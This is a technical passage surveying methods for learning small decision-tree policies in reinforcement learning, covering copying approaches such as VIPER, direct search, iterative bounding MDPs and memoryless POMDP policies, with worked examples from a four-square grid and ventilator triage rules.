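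*SPOT* includes a proof that the method converges to the optimum, but only if the trees can take the best action in every state. The proof therefore doesn't cover cases where the size limit makes the best tree worse than the best unrestricted policy. The experiments add some random actions while computing the values, which may help the search escape from dead ends like the traveller's.

The tests covered nine MDPs with up to 7,958 states and gave each method an hour. *SPOT* beat OMDT on five of the nine at depth three and on seven at depth four. The starting tree could matter more than the method. On the firewire problem at depth three, OMDT scored 0.05 and *SPOT* −0.01, but *SPOT* reached 0.64 when it started from a tree OMDT had found in five minutes. On the tiger and antelope game, starting from such a tree lowered *SPOT*'s score from 0.84 to 0.65.

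*SPOT* was compared only with OMDT, so these results don't show that it beats copying. On tic-tac-toe, where VIPER had clearly beaten OMDT, every depth-three run of *SPOT* and OMDT ended with a negative score.

### Learning from a simulator

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO ("decision tree policy optimization"), a method that doesn't need a model of the environment. DTPO uses policy gradients, which means it runs the current policy and makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected. Policy gradients are commonly used to train neural networks, but they rely on small adjustments, which a tree doesn't allow because moving one test can change many actions at once.

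DTPO avoids this problem by fitting a new tree in every round. It starts with a single leaf that gives each action the same probability. In each round, it runs the policy for 10,000 steps, calculates slightly better action probabilities for the states it visited, and fits a new tree to them. A neural network helps estimate how good each action was, but it is not part of the finished policy. Every tenth round, DTPO makes a copy of the tree that always takes the most likely action, and tests it. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of these copies.

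DTPO collects its data from the states the tree itself visits, which avoids the flaw that hurt VIPER in the lake problem. But it loses anything it learned earlier that the latest batch doesn't cover, so it needs large batches. It can also get stuck on a policy that no small change improves, and it doesn't guarantee that its tree is the best one or within a known distance of the best.

Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 tasks, limiting each tree to 16 leaves. VIPER's teacher could be poor this time, because it was a neural network trained by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. They also trained a neural network by policy gradients. The table gives average returns on six of the tasks (higher is better).

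| Task | Q-learning network (VIPER's teacher) | VIPER | Policy-gradient network | DTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake 12×12 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −154 | −207 | −149 | −628 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 306 | 367 | 493 | 494 |
| Robot crossing a cube | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.86 |

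VIPER had the higher average on ten of the 17 tasks and DTPO on seven, often by less than the margin of error. Vos and Verwer conclude that the two perform about equally well. Which one wins depends mostly on which kind of training suits the task. VIPER failed on the cube and the antelope because its teacher had failed, so those results are weak evidence about how well a good policy can be copied into a small tree.

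Tic-tac-toe is the clearest case in which copying itself caused the loss. The teacher was nearly perfect, but VIPER's tree lost a third of its return, and DTPO found a better tree of the same size.

On the lake, however, copying beat direct search. VIPER's tree got across in 62% of attempts, almost as often as its teacher, while DTPO managed 15%. The only reward is at the goal, so a method that rarely gets there has little to learn from. VIPER's 62% is also far better than the 11% of the printed depth-three tree, though the two experiments used different teachers and different limits. A tree with 16 leaves can be deeper than four tests in some places and shallower in others, so it can put its tests where they are most useful. The poor result from copying on the lake under a depth limit of three therefore doesn't carry over to every small tree.

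The number of leaves needed for a near-optimal return varies widely by task. Vos and Verwer needed four for balancing the pole, eight for the 4×4 lake and 16 for the pendulum. For a harder task, in which the pole starts hanging below the cart, they give 64 in one place and at least 128 in another. The methods differed mainly in smaller trees. VIPER did better on the pendulum with 8 and 16 leaves, while DTPO did better on the hanging pole with 16 to 128. These comparisons use the best of six runs, but on average over three runs, VIPER was slightly ahead on the hanging pole at 16 leaves.

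*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduces SYMPOL, which also trains trees in a simulator. It is designed to avoid a drop in performance at the end of training. Copying causes such a drop when the tree can't match its teacher. "Soft" trees, which blend both branches of every test so that gradients work, lose performance when they are converted into ordinary trees. SYMPOL acts with an ordinary tree throughout and treats each yes-or-no test as a smooth curve only when calculating how to adjust the tree.

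People therefore read exactly the tree that SYMPOL trained, which Marton and colleagues describe as having no "information loss". SYMPOL does not guarantee that this tree is close to the best one of its size, and it can be much worse. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that SYMPOL is consistently among the best interpretable methods on standard control tasks, with its largest gains on landing a spacecraft and controlling a pendulum. Its trees average about 50 nodes, or roughly 25 tests, which is small compared with VIPER's larger trees but a lot for a person to follow.

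### A copied tree for rationing computing power

Copying remains attractive when someone has already solved the problem. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (Sanabria, 2026) studies how a language model provider should ration its computers when demand is high. The provider can send some customers to a weaker, faster model, but dissatisfied customers ask again, which can cancel out the time saved. In one example, the weaker model takes 60 milliseconds per answer instead of 100, but 48% of its answers lead to another attempt, so each task takes 115 milliseconds on average.

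Sanabria first computes a policy that chooses a model for each class of customer from the hour and the current backlog. This policy is a large table, which staff would struggle to apply, so he fits a tree of depth three for each class. The fit minimises

Σ μ(t, N) · [ Q(t, N, x, tree's action) − Q(t, N, x, a\*) ]

summed over hours t, backlogs N and customer classes x. Q is the expected cost of an action if the solved policy takes over afterwards, a\* is the solved policy's action, and μ is how often the solved policy meets that hour and backlog.

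In simulations based on public data about five providers and assumptions about customer behaviour, the trees cost 0.48% more than the solved policy for Anthropic and 0.23% more for OpenAI. For Google, the tree cost 3.70% less, which is possible because the solved policy is itself an approximation.

The formula measures how much return each mistake loses, but it weights mistakes by how often the solved policy visits each state. The identity for lost return uses the tree's own visits instead. VIPER's later rounds partly correct for this, but Sanabria fits each tree only once. This could matter in the Google case, where the solved policy moves customers to weaker models before a surge and never lets a large backlog build up. States with a large backlog therefore get little or no weight, and the fit hardly constrains what the tree does in them. If a mistake or a bad forecast creates a large backlog,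 the wrong choice can set off so many repeat requests that the queue keeps growing.

Sanabria did run the finished trees in simulation, so the small losses are real within his model. They don't come from the formula alone.

### When a copy is good enough

If a copied tree comes within 1% of the unrestricted optimum, even the best tree of the same size can improve on it by at most 1%, so further search is hardly worthwhile. The rationing trees are probably that close to the optimum, though there is some doubt because the policy they copy is only approximately optimal.

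A tree can come close to its teacher and still fall short of the optimal policy. On the 12×12 lake, VIPER's 16-leaf tree was within two percentage points of its teacher, but the optimal policy gets across 92% of the time. The tree's shortfall may come partly from its small size and partly from a poor teacher, and comparing the tree with its teacher can't separate the two.

Copying is most likely to miss the best simple policy when the size limit is tight and the teacher's strategy needs more tests than the limit allows. It can also miss it when there are many optimal policies and the teacher happens to follow a complicated one. In either case, a better teacher may not help. With a full model, a sensible next step is to start a direct search from the copied tree, as Andriushchenko and colleagues did on their largest problem. With only a simulator, the mixed results of DTPO and VIPER are a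 reason to run both and keep the better tree. Neither method gives an upper bound on the reward a tree of that size could achieve, so the designer still won't know how far the chosen tree is from the best one.

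## A four-square grid: putting a price on each test

Nobody knows the best small tree for most tasks, so when a method such as DTPO returns a poor one, it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the size limit was too strict. Kohler and colleagues therefore use a grid of four squares, where the best tree can be found by inspection.

```
           x ≤ 1          x > 1
y > 1      top left       top right
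y ≤ 1      bottom left    goal
```

The agent can move left, right, up or down, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there and earns 1 for every move. All other moves earn 0. The agent is equally likely to start in any of the four squares, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

An agent that starts at the goal earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The optimal return is 99 from either square next to the goal and 98.01 from the top left, so the average over the four squares is 99.00. A tree with one test earns the same return by going right if x ≤ 1 and down otherwise. Requiring an interpretable policy therefore loses no return as long as the policy may contain one test. Kohler and colleagues wanted to know whether reinforcement learning could find this tree without a teacher.

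### Turning tests into actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* introduced a way to use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for a tree. It changes the problem so that the agent can either move or take a test, such as "is x at most 1?", and must choose between these actions using only the results of its earlier tests. An iterative bounding MDP tracks both the agent's true position and a set of bounds on each coordinate.

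1. At the start, the bounds are as wide as possible. In the grid, both x and y lie between 0 and 2, so the agent could be anywhere.
2. A test leaves the agent where it is and tightens the bounds. It earns a fixed reward, written ζ (zeta), which the designer chooses and which may be negative.
3. A move changes the position and earns whatever it would earn in the original problem. The bounds then go back to their widest values.

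Suppose the agent starts in the top left square. It tests whether x ≤ 1, earns ζ, and learns that it is in the left column. It moves right, earns nothing, and forgets what it has learned. It repeats the test, earns ζ again, and learns that it is now in the right column, so it moves down and reaches the goal.

When ζ is negative, it acts as a penalty on complexity. The agent incurs the penalty every time it asks a question, even if the question appears only once in the tree. The same kind of penalty gave the signpost rule 7 − 3λ in the two-road example.

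### Reading a policy as a tree

The top of the tree is the policy's action at the widest bounds. If that action is a test, its two possible answers lead to two sets of tighter bounds, and the policy's action at each set comes next in the tree. This repeats along each branch until the action is a move. The tree for the grid has only three entries. The policy tests x at the widest bounds, goes right when x lies between 0 and 1, and goes down when x lies between 1 and 2.

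This only works for policies that meet three conditions, which Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023) give in *Limits of Actor-Critic Algorithms for Decision Tree Policies Learning in IBMDPs*. The policy can't use the true position, because a tree's only information about the input is the answers to its tests. A policy that could use it would have no reason to test anything. The policy also can't use the history, because every decision starts again from the top of the tree. Finally, it must be deterministic, because each node of an ordinary tree holds one fixed test or action.

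A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent receives an observation that may not reveal the full state. Here the agent observes the bounds but not the true position. Kohler and colleagues point out that finding the best tree in an iterative bounding MDP means finding the best deterministic memoryless policy in a POMDP. Researchers had been studying that problem since the 1990s, and much of what they found was discouraging.

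### What each policy earns

The return of the one-test tree can be worked out by starting from the goal. At the goal, the agent alternates between a test, which earns ζ, and a move, which earns 1. If V is its return from there,

V = ζ + γ + γ²V, so V = (ζ + γ) / (1 − γ²)

From either neighbouring square, the agent tests, moves to the goal without earning anything, and then continues as above, for a return of ζ + γ²V. From the top left, it needs two tests and two moves to reach the goal, for a return of ζ + γ²ζ + γ⁴V. Averaging over the four starting squares with γ = 0.99 gives 48.76 + 50.25ζ.

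The "always right" policy never tests. It earns 100 when it starts at the goal and 99 when it starts at the bottom left, but from the top row it gets stuck in the top right corner and earns nothing, so its average is 49.75. An agent that tests forever and never moves earns 100ζ.

| Policy | Return | At ζ = 0 | At ζ = 0.5 | At ζ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 49.75 | 49.75 | 49.75 | 49.75 |
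| One-test tree | 48.76 + 50.25ζ | 48.76 | 73.89 | 99.01 |
| Endless testing | 100ζ | 0 | 50 | 100 |

Among these three, "always right" is best when ζ is below about 0.02, the one-test tree is best from there to about 0.98, and endless testing is best above that. Kohler and colleagues give the tree's range as 0 to 1, which is close. (From about 0.96 to 1, some policies that move in certain squares and test forever in others do slightly better than all three.)

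The designer has to reward the agent for each test, even though the aim is a policy with few tests, because a test takes up a time step. At the goal, "always right" earns 1 at every step, while the tree earns 1 at every second step and ζ in between, so each test there reduces the agent's reward by 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0, the tree earns less than a rule that reaches the goal from only half the squares, even though the tree reaches it from all of them.

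*Iterative Bounding MDPs* avoided this by using a separate discount factor for tests. If that factor is 1, testing does not delay later rewards, and ζ can be a small penalty, as intended. In the four-square grid, the tree would then earn 99.00 + 100ζ and beat "always right" as long as the penalty for each test was less than about 0.49. Kohler and colleagues use the same discount factor for tests and moves, so their ζ has to compensate for the delay before it can measure how much simplicity is worth.

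### Flipping a coin

Consider an agent that never tests and flips a coin before every move, going right on heads and down on tails. It can't get stuck. From the top left, either move brings it next to the goal. From there, one of the two moves reaches the goal and the other runs into a wall, so it arrives after two tries on average. Its return is 98.27. (Kohler and colleagues' formula gives about 98.5, because it includes moves the grid doesn't allow, such as one from the top left straight to the goal.)

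The coin-flipping policy beats the one-test tree at every ζ for which the tree is the best of the three deterministic policies. At ζ = 0.5 the margin is more than 24. Most of that margin comes from making tests take time. In the original grid, where a person can read a tree without losing a turn, the tree earns 99.00 and the coin-flipping policy earns 98.27.

The coin makes a much bigger difference if the policy may not contain any tests. The best deterministic rule without a test is 49.25 below the unrestricted optimum, while the coin-flipping policy is only 0.73 below it. Nearly all of the deterministic rule's loss therefore comes from requiring the rule to be deterministic as well as simple.

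Whether a random rule is explainable is debatable. "Flip a coin and go right or down" is shorter than any tree with a test in it, and anyone can follow it. But nobody can use it to predict the agent's next move, and the usual check of whether a person understands a policy is whether they can work out its action by hand. Kohler and colleagues leave random policies out and call interpreting them an open problem.

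Randomness also helps only when wrong moves do little harm. In the grid, a wrong move wastes one step. In the two-road example, most wrong turns end in a pit, and a traveller who isn't allowed to use tests does best by always turning right.

### What was known about memoryless policies

A simpler example shows how large these differences can get. It comes from a 1994 paper by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. A system has two states that look the same to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns R and switches to the other state, while B loses R and changes nothing. In the other state, the two actions swap roles. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, the returns are:

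| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Sees the state and always picks the right action | 100 |
| Alternates between A and B | at least 98 |
| Picks A or B at random | 0 |
| Always A, or always B | at most −98 |

An agent that always picks A can earn 1 at most once and then loses 1 at every step. Choosing at random breaks even on average. Alternating works almost perfectly, but the agent has to remember its last action. Raising R can make the gaps between these policies arbitrarily large, so there is no general limit on how much a policy may lose by being memoryless, or by being both memoryless and deterministic.

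Singh and colleagues also show that a POMDP, unlike an ordinary MDP, may have no memoryless policy that is best from every observation. Changing the action for one observation can raise the value of a second observation while lowering the value of a third.

The four-square grid has a similar conflict. At ζ = 0.5, an agent in the top right corner that hasn't yet tested anything would earn 99 by always going down and about 74 by following the tree. But it can't know it is there, and following the tree earns more on average across all four squares, 73.89 compared with 49.75 for always going down.

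This creates a problem for Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next. When the state is hidden, the value of an observation depends on which states the agent is likely to be in when it sees that observation, and that depends on the policy. Singh and colleagues prove that Q-learning with a fixed exploring policy settles on values weighted by how often that policy visits each hidden state, but the policy Q-learning finally returns may visit quite different states. VIPER had a similar problem on the frozen lake, where it fitted its tree partly to places that its own agent never reached.

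In the grid, this probably puts the tree at a disadvantage. An exploring agent soon reaches the goal and stays there, and at the goal any move earns 1 while a test earns only ζ. So most of its experience of moving without a test comes from the goal, the one square where it never needs a test.

Knowing the full model doesn't make the problem easy, either. Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy in a POMDP is NP-hard. Even the four-square grid has nine possible observations and six actions (four moves and two tests), which makes about ten million deterministic memoryless policies, though many of them behave identically. The best deterministic memoryless policy may also be useless. Kaelbling (1996) mentions an agent looking for a printer that would take infinitely many steps on average under any such policy.

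These are worst cases, and some POMDPs are much easier. Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, tested a maze in which the agent sees only the eight squares around it. An agent that knows its position needs 404 steps in total to reach the goal once from each of the 46 starting squares. Littman had shown by exhaustive search that the best memoryless policy needs 416, only 3% more. Loch and Singh found an equally good policy with Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning. Sarsa(λ) passes each reward back to several recent actions directly, so it relies less on the misleading value of the next observation.

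In a smaller maze, they checked all 4,096 memoryless policies and confirmed that Sarsa(λ) had found the best one. But that policy earned only 0.024 per step. When they let the agent also use its previous observation, it earned 0.112. So a learning method can find the best memoryless policy and still return a poor one, if ruling out memory greatly reduces the reward available.

### How often learning found the tree

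*Iterative Bounding MDPs* compared its learning method, CUSTARD, with VIPER on a three-lane road 50 units long. Lane one has no potholes but gives 10% less reward per unit travelled. The other two lanes give the full reward, with a penalty of 5 for each pothole driven through. A large decision tree can switch lanes to avoid the potholes, but a small one has too few branches to account for them all.

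When the depth limit was too tight for dodging potholes, CUSTARD used lane one, while VIPER still trained its tree to imitate an expert that changed lanes. CUSTARD earned more at each depth tested. Staying in lane one throughout needs no tests and earns about 45 out of 50, so the size limit again changes the strategy. However, the road was designed so that pruning the best large tree wouldn't produce the best small one.

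CUSTARD also found smaller trees than VIPER on a production task, in which the agent has to make items in the right order. With seven items, both methods earned optimal or near-optimal returns, but CUSTARD's trees had an average depth of about four and VIPER's about six. The training of VIPER's teacher did not favour simple behaviour, and the tree copied the teacher's complications.

Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce CUSTARD's reported success on a third task, balancing a pole on a cart with a tree of depth two. The original experiments reported average scores of about 199 or 200, out of a maximum of 200. In the rerun, the policy-gradient version averaged 139 with its best settings, and the Q-learning version averaged 53 with its best settings. Copied trees typically scored 185, and the best reached 200. Direct learning sometimes produced a good tree, with scores of up to 175, but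 its most common result was a tree that repeated one action and scored about 10.

This rerun is in a supplement that may not have been peer reviewed. It also wasn't an exact repeat, because the original paper didn't explain how it enforced the depth limit, so Kohler and colleagues had to try several ways. In their set-up, an ordinary Q-learning network had trouble balancing the pole even when it didn't have to produce a tree, so the 53 is weak evidence about trees in particular. The policy-gradient result is harder to dismiss, because the ordinary version of that method quickly learned to balance the pole perfectly.

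The four-square grid removes most of these complications because it involves no neural networks and the best tree is known. Kohler and colleagues ran six learning methods on it at 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1, with 100 runs per value. None reliably found the one-test tree. At ζ = 0.5, nearly all Q-learning runs ended with a tree that had no test and always made the same move, which earns about 24 less than the best tree.

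They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried many learning rates, exploration schedules and other settings, with ten runs of a million steps for each combination. Q-learning found the best tree in 3% of these runs. When the agent could see its true position, the same algorithm found an optimal policy 50% of the time, both in the original grid and in the version with tests added. The extra actions can't explain the drop, because they were present in both versions with tests. The difference between those two versions was whether the agent could see its position.

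The 3% is an average over good and bad settings, and someone who tuned the method carefully would do better. Some of the six methods were "asymmetric", which means they use the true position during training to estimate values but produce a policy that depends only on the bounds. CUSTARD does the same. With its best settings, asymmetric Q-learning found the best tree in all ten runs, so the tree can be learned despite the hidden states. But finding those settings took a search over 768 combinations, while a person can find the tree by looking at the grid.

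### A version without the hidden-state problem

To check that the hidden position caused the problem, Kohler and colleagues changed the task so that the agent's actions no longer affect where it goes. Each of the four squares is now labeled red or green. The agent has to name its current square's label, and it then moves to a random square whatever it answers. It still sees only the bounds and still earns ζ for each test.

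Here the learning methods consistently found the best tree. The agent's position is still hidden, but the chance of being in each square, given the bounds, is now the same under every policy. The agent therefore needs only the bounds to predict its rewards, and they can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2023) had proved this for classification tasks in general.

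The hidden position is one obstacle, and approximation error is another. In their 2023 study of actor-critic algorithms, the same researchers tried neural-network methods on classification tasks with 16 data points, each solvable by a tree of depth two. The networks did not consistently find the best trees, even though the answers had no effect on which point came next. When the researchers replaced parts of the method with exact calculations, they traced most of the failure to errors in the networks' approximations. A method for larger problems, where tables of values are impractical, would have to deal with both obstacles.

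### Equally good teachers, different trees

Copying a teacher avoids the hidden-state problem because the teacher sees the full state while it learns. But on the same grid, whether copying works depends on a detail that would not normally matter.

From the top left, going right and going down are equally good, and at the goal any of the four moves earns 1. This gives eight optimal policies, all with a return of 99.00. Only two of them fit into a tree with one test, which can use at most two different moves.

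Suppose the teacher goes right in both left-hand squares, down in the top right, and left at the goal. That makes three different moves, so a one-test tree has to disagree with the teacher somewhere. Two trees come equally close:

| Left column | Right column | Disagrees with the teacher at | Return in the original grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | down | the goal | 99.00 |
| right | left | the top right | 49.75 |

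Both trees match the teacher in three squares out of four. One tree disagrees at the goal, which is harmless because every move there is equally good. The other disagrees in the top right, which sends the agent back and forth along the top row forever. A method that counts disagreements over recorded visits is likely to choose this worse tree, because the teacher spends most of its time at the goal.

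In 100 runs, Kohler and colleagues trained teachers by Q-learning and copied them with DAgger and VIPER. The teachers consistently learned an optimal policy. When the program broke ties by always taking the first of the equally good moves on its list, the teacher usually went left at the goal, and copying produced fewer optimal trees. When it broke ties at random, VIPER almost always found the best tree.

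VIPER's weights should in principle prevent the mistake. Even the worst action at the goal loses nothing, so with exact values VIPER would give that square zero weight. But this teacher's values were estimates, and they could be too low for actions it had rarely tried at the goal. That may be why VIPER's performance also suffered, though the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

The teacher is already optimal, so a better one would not help here. A teacher that chose among equally good actions in a way that suits a small tree would help, but training a teacher without regard to the tree does not favor such choices. Andriushchenko and colleagues had the same difficulty on larger problems, using optimal policies from a standard solver.

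### The case for copying anyway

Kohler and colleagues conclude that trying to overcome the hidden-state problem "seems like a bad research direction". They recommend copying, or training trees whose shape is fixed in advance, as SYMPOL does. They argue that copying has long worked well in practice and that iterative bounding MDPs have further drawbacks. Someone has to decide which tests to offer the agent, and there is no obvious way to choose a ζ that gives a tree of the desired size. In the grid, nearly every ζ between 0 and 1 favours the same tree, and values outside that range favour either no tests or endless ones.

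Their evidence is good reason to doubt this way of learning trees, but it doesn't show that copying finds the best simple policy. A designer who copies can at least guard against unlucky tie-breaking with little extra work, by training several teachers that break ties differently and keeping the tree with the highest return.

The experiments also aren't evidence against direct search with a full model. OMDT treats tests as taking no time, and it doesn't have to learn from another policy's visits. It still has to assign one action to all the states that share a leaf, which is the same restriction that hides the agent's position in the grid. In OMDT the resulting difficulty is running time, as it was on the 12×12 lake.

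## Ventilator triage: rules that staff can follow under pressure

When a hospital runs short of ventilators, staff need a rule for deciding who gets one. The rule can use only a few facts about each patient, so it has to treat many different patients alike. Grand-Clément and colleagues used the records of COVID-19 patients in New York City to test the state's official rules and to compute small decision trees that could replace them.

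### The official rules

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law wrote its *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) for a severe influenza pandemic. Their main aim is to save the most lives, judged only by whether patients survive the present illness, not by how many years they might live afterwards. The Task Force considered several other methods, including order of arrival, a lottery, doctors' judgement alone, and ranking patients by occupation or age, but chose a protocol based on clinical measurements.

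The rules are voluntary, so they work only if staff and the public accept them. The Task Force held 13 focus groups around the state before revising its first draft. *Allocation of Ventilators in a Public Health Disaster*, by Powell, Christ and Birkhead, lists transparency as one of five ethical principles behind that draft. Publishing the rules also allowed people to object to them. In April 2020 Disability Rights New York filed a federal complaint about the guidelines, and nine days later the New York Civil Liberties Union (2020) wrote to the federal health department about the complaint.

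Rules that use little information can leave out details staff need to assess a patient. In *A retrospective cohort pilot study to evaluate a triage tool* (2009), triage officers applied a similar protocol from Ontario to past cases. They often disagreed, though one officer accounted for most of the disagreement. In about a fifth of cases, they found they had too little information for a clear picture of the patient. More information would have helped, but it would have made the protocol harder to use in a crisis.

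New York's protocol relies mainly on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4. A higher total means a sicker patient. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* describes the steps. On admission, staff first exclude patients whose condition would kill them almost at once even with aggressive treatment. They then calculate everyone else's SOFA score and reassess each patient after 48 and 120 hours.

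The score on admission determines the patient's priority class. In the version in *Investigating Ethical Tradeoffs in Crisis Standards of Care*, a score of up to 7 gives the highest priority, 8 to 11 intermediate, and 12 or more the lowest. A lottery decides between patients in the same class. Patients in the lowest class get a ventilator only if there is a surplus, according to *Simulating crisis triage* (2026). Patients who are well enough to do without a ventilator also have low priority, because giving them one would save few lives.

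Staff can take a ventilator away at the two reassessments, at 48 and 120 hours. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a set of slides about their study, Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues draw the official rules as three decision trees. The admission tree has three tests. The 48-hour tree also has three: whether the score is above 11, whether it is falling, and whether it is below 8. The 120-hour tree has five, including whether the score has fallen by more than three points.

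These trees are short, but applying the rules still takes some judgement. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines* turned the protocol into a program and found that some exclusion criteria were not quantitative and needed clinical interpretation.

### One tree for each decision

Grand-Clément and colleagues model triage as a finite-horizon MDP, meaning one with a fixed number of decisions. There are three, at 0, 48 and 120 hours. Each state describes a patient at one of these times, for example by the SOFA score and whether it is falling. The action at 0 hours is to provide or withhold the ventilator, and at the later times to continue or withdraw it.

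The model follows a single patient, so it has no queue. It can represent scarcity only through the rewards, which have to penalize ventilator use. Otherwise the best policy would be to ventilate everybody for as long as it might help.

A tree policy in this model has a separate tree for each decision time, whereas the agent on the frozen lake used the same tree at every step.

If there were only one decision, finding the best tree policy would be the same as finding the best classification tree. Each state would be a data point, weighted by the share of patients who arrive in it, and the penalty for a wrong label would be the reward lost by choosing the wrong action. The search is therefore NP-hard even with a single decision. For this reason, Grand-Clément and colleagues also study a narrower problem, in which the tests in every tree are already fixed and only the action for each leaf must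 be chosen. This narrower problem has its own complications.

### A hospital with two decisions

In a hypothetical example, a hospital receives 200 patients who need a ventilator, 100 with a lower SOFA score and 100 with a higher one. After 48 hours on a ventilator, all the lower-score patients are recovering, while half of the higher-score patients are recovering and half are failing. If they stay on the ventilator, 80% of recovering patients and 10% of failing patients survive.

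A patient without a ventilator dies. The hospital sends the spare ventilator to another hospital, where it has a 50% chance of saving a life if it leaves immediately and a 40% chance if it leaves after 48 hours.

If the policy can be as complex as needed, the hospital should admit everyone, keep recovering patients on their ventilators and take failing patients off theirs. This saves 120 of the 150 recovering patients and 20 people elsewhere, for a total of 140 lives.

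Now suppose the 48-hour rule cannot include a test to separate patients, perhaps because telling the two kinds apart takes too long. Staff must then either keep every patient on the ventilator at that point or withdraw it from all of them. The arrival rule can still use the SOFA score.

| Rule at arrival | Rule at 48 hours | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Admit everyone | Keep recovering patients, withdraw from failing ones (needs a test) | 140 |
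| Admit lower scores only | Keep everyone | 130 |
| Admit everyone | Keep everyone | 125 |
| Admit nobody | No patients left | 100 |
| Admit everyone | Withdraw from everyone | 80 |

Under the best simple policy, the hospital refuses the higher-score patients at arrival, while under the best unrestricted policy it gives all of them a trial. The simplicity requirement applies only to the 48-hour rule, but it changes what the hospital should do at arrival.

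A designer who fits each tree to the unrestricted optimum would miss this. The optimum admits everyone, so a tree with no tests matches its first decision exactly. Once everyone is admitted, the better of the two options at 48 hours is to keep them all, and the hospital saves 125 lives instead of 130. Admitting a higher-score patient saves 0.6 lives on average if staff will later withdraw the ventilator from those who are failing. If staff will keep everyone, admitting that patient saves only 0.45, less than the 0.5 saved by sending the ventilator away immediately. The best first decision depends on which later decisions the rule allows, as it did at junction A on the two roads.

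### What the best actions depend on

Suppose the rule for arrival cannot include a test either, so staff must admit everyone or refuse everyone. With 100 patients in each group, admitting and keeping everyone saves 125 lives, while refusing everyone saves 100. If only 20 of the 200 patients have lower scores, admitting and keeping everyone saves 16 of them and 81 of the others, or 97 lives, so refusing everyone is better because it still saves 100. Admitting and keeping everyone is better only when more than one patient in seven has a lower score.

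The best simple rule depends on the starting point, as in the example of the traveller and the two roads. Two hospitals with the same equipment and the same survival rates may therefore need different rules because their patients differ. Garcia, Steimle and colleagues (2021) prove a similar dependence for simple treatment plans for high blood pressure.

The best actions may also depend on the patient's history. Suppose a ventilator freed at 48 hours has a 46% chance of saving a life instead of 40%, and there is still no test at arrival. The best rule without memory admits everyone, keeps them all on ventilators and saves 125 lives. If staff remember each patient's first score, they can keep the lower-score group on ventilators and withdraw them from the higher-score group, which saves 126. The official rules use a little of this memory, because they depend on whether the score is falling.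 An MDP can include the change in score in its state, so that a memoryless policy can use it.

Randomness never helps here. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, with the trees fixed, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. Suppose staff keep a random share of the patients in one leaf on ventilators and follow fixed rules everywhere else. Each patient passes through the 48-hour tree only once, so the expected number of lives saved changes in a straight line as the share goes from none to all. Keeping none or keeping all is therefore at least as good as keeping any share in between.

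Flipping a coin helped in the four-square grid, where the agent had to use the same rule at every step. With a separate rule for each step, the agent could move right and then down, which reaches the goal from every square without a test or a coin.

### Why working backwards fails

The Bellman equation works backwards by settling each state separately, which isn't possible when states share a leaf. For a leaf L at decision time t, the right action is the one that maximises

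Σ μₜ(s) · Qₜ(s, a), summed over the states s in L

Here μₜ(s) is the share of patients in state s at time t, and Qₜ(s, a) is the expected return if staff take action a and then follow the later trees.

If every state has its own leaf, μ makes no difference, because multiplying the values of all the options for one state by the same number doesn't change which is best. When states share a leaf, μ determines which patients' interests count for more. But μ depends on the earlier decisions and Q depends on the later ones. In the invented hospital, whether to keep everyone at 48 hours depends on whom staff admitted, and whom they should admit depends on what will happen at 48 hours, so neither decision can be settled first.

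### The algorithm

Grand-Clément and colleagues get around this by working backwards anyway, with a guess in place of μ. They give every state at a decision time the same weight. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. At the last decision time, calculate the expected return of each action in each state.
2. Fit a small tree that chooses an action for each leaf, so as to get the highest total return over all states, counted equally.
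3. Calculate the value of each state when staff follow this tree.
4. Go back one decision time. For each state and action, add the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state under the trees already fitted. Then return to step 2, and stop after fitting the first tree.

The algorithm evaluates each early decision by what the later trees will actually do, which avoids the error of fitting to the unrestricted optimum. In the invented hospital, with the original 40%, it starts at 48 hours and weights recovering and failing patients equally. Keeping patients on ventilators saves an average of 0.45 lives, compared with 0.4 for withdrawing them, so the rule is to keep everyone on. The algorithm then moves back to arrival. Admitting a patient from the lower-score group saves 0.8 lives, compared with 0.5 for refusing, while admitting one from the higher-score group saves 0.45, compared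 with the same 0.5. It therefore admits the first group and refuses the second, which gives the best simple policy.

But the guess can go wrong. If the 40% is 46% instead, withdrawing the ventilator at 48 hours looks slightly better than keeping the patient on it (0.46 against 0.45), so the algorithm withdraws it from everyone. Admitting a patient is then worth only 0.46, so the algorithm refuses everyone at arrival and saves 100 lives. The best simple policy still saves 130 by admitting the lower-score group and keeping them on ventilators. The calculation gave failing patients half the weight, although this policy never produces any.

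In this case, it wouldn't help to run the resulting policy, count how often patients reach each state, and repeat the calculation with those counts as weights. The policy admits nobody, so there would be no patients to count.

Grand-Clément and colleagues don't claim that their algorithm finds the best tree policy, or one within a known distance of it. Each round also includes a classification-tree problem, which is hard to solve exactly for large trees. The algorithm's advantage is that it breaks one large search into three smaller ones. Whether equal weights do much harm depends on the data, so the resulting rules have to be tested.

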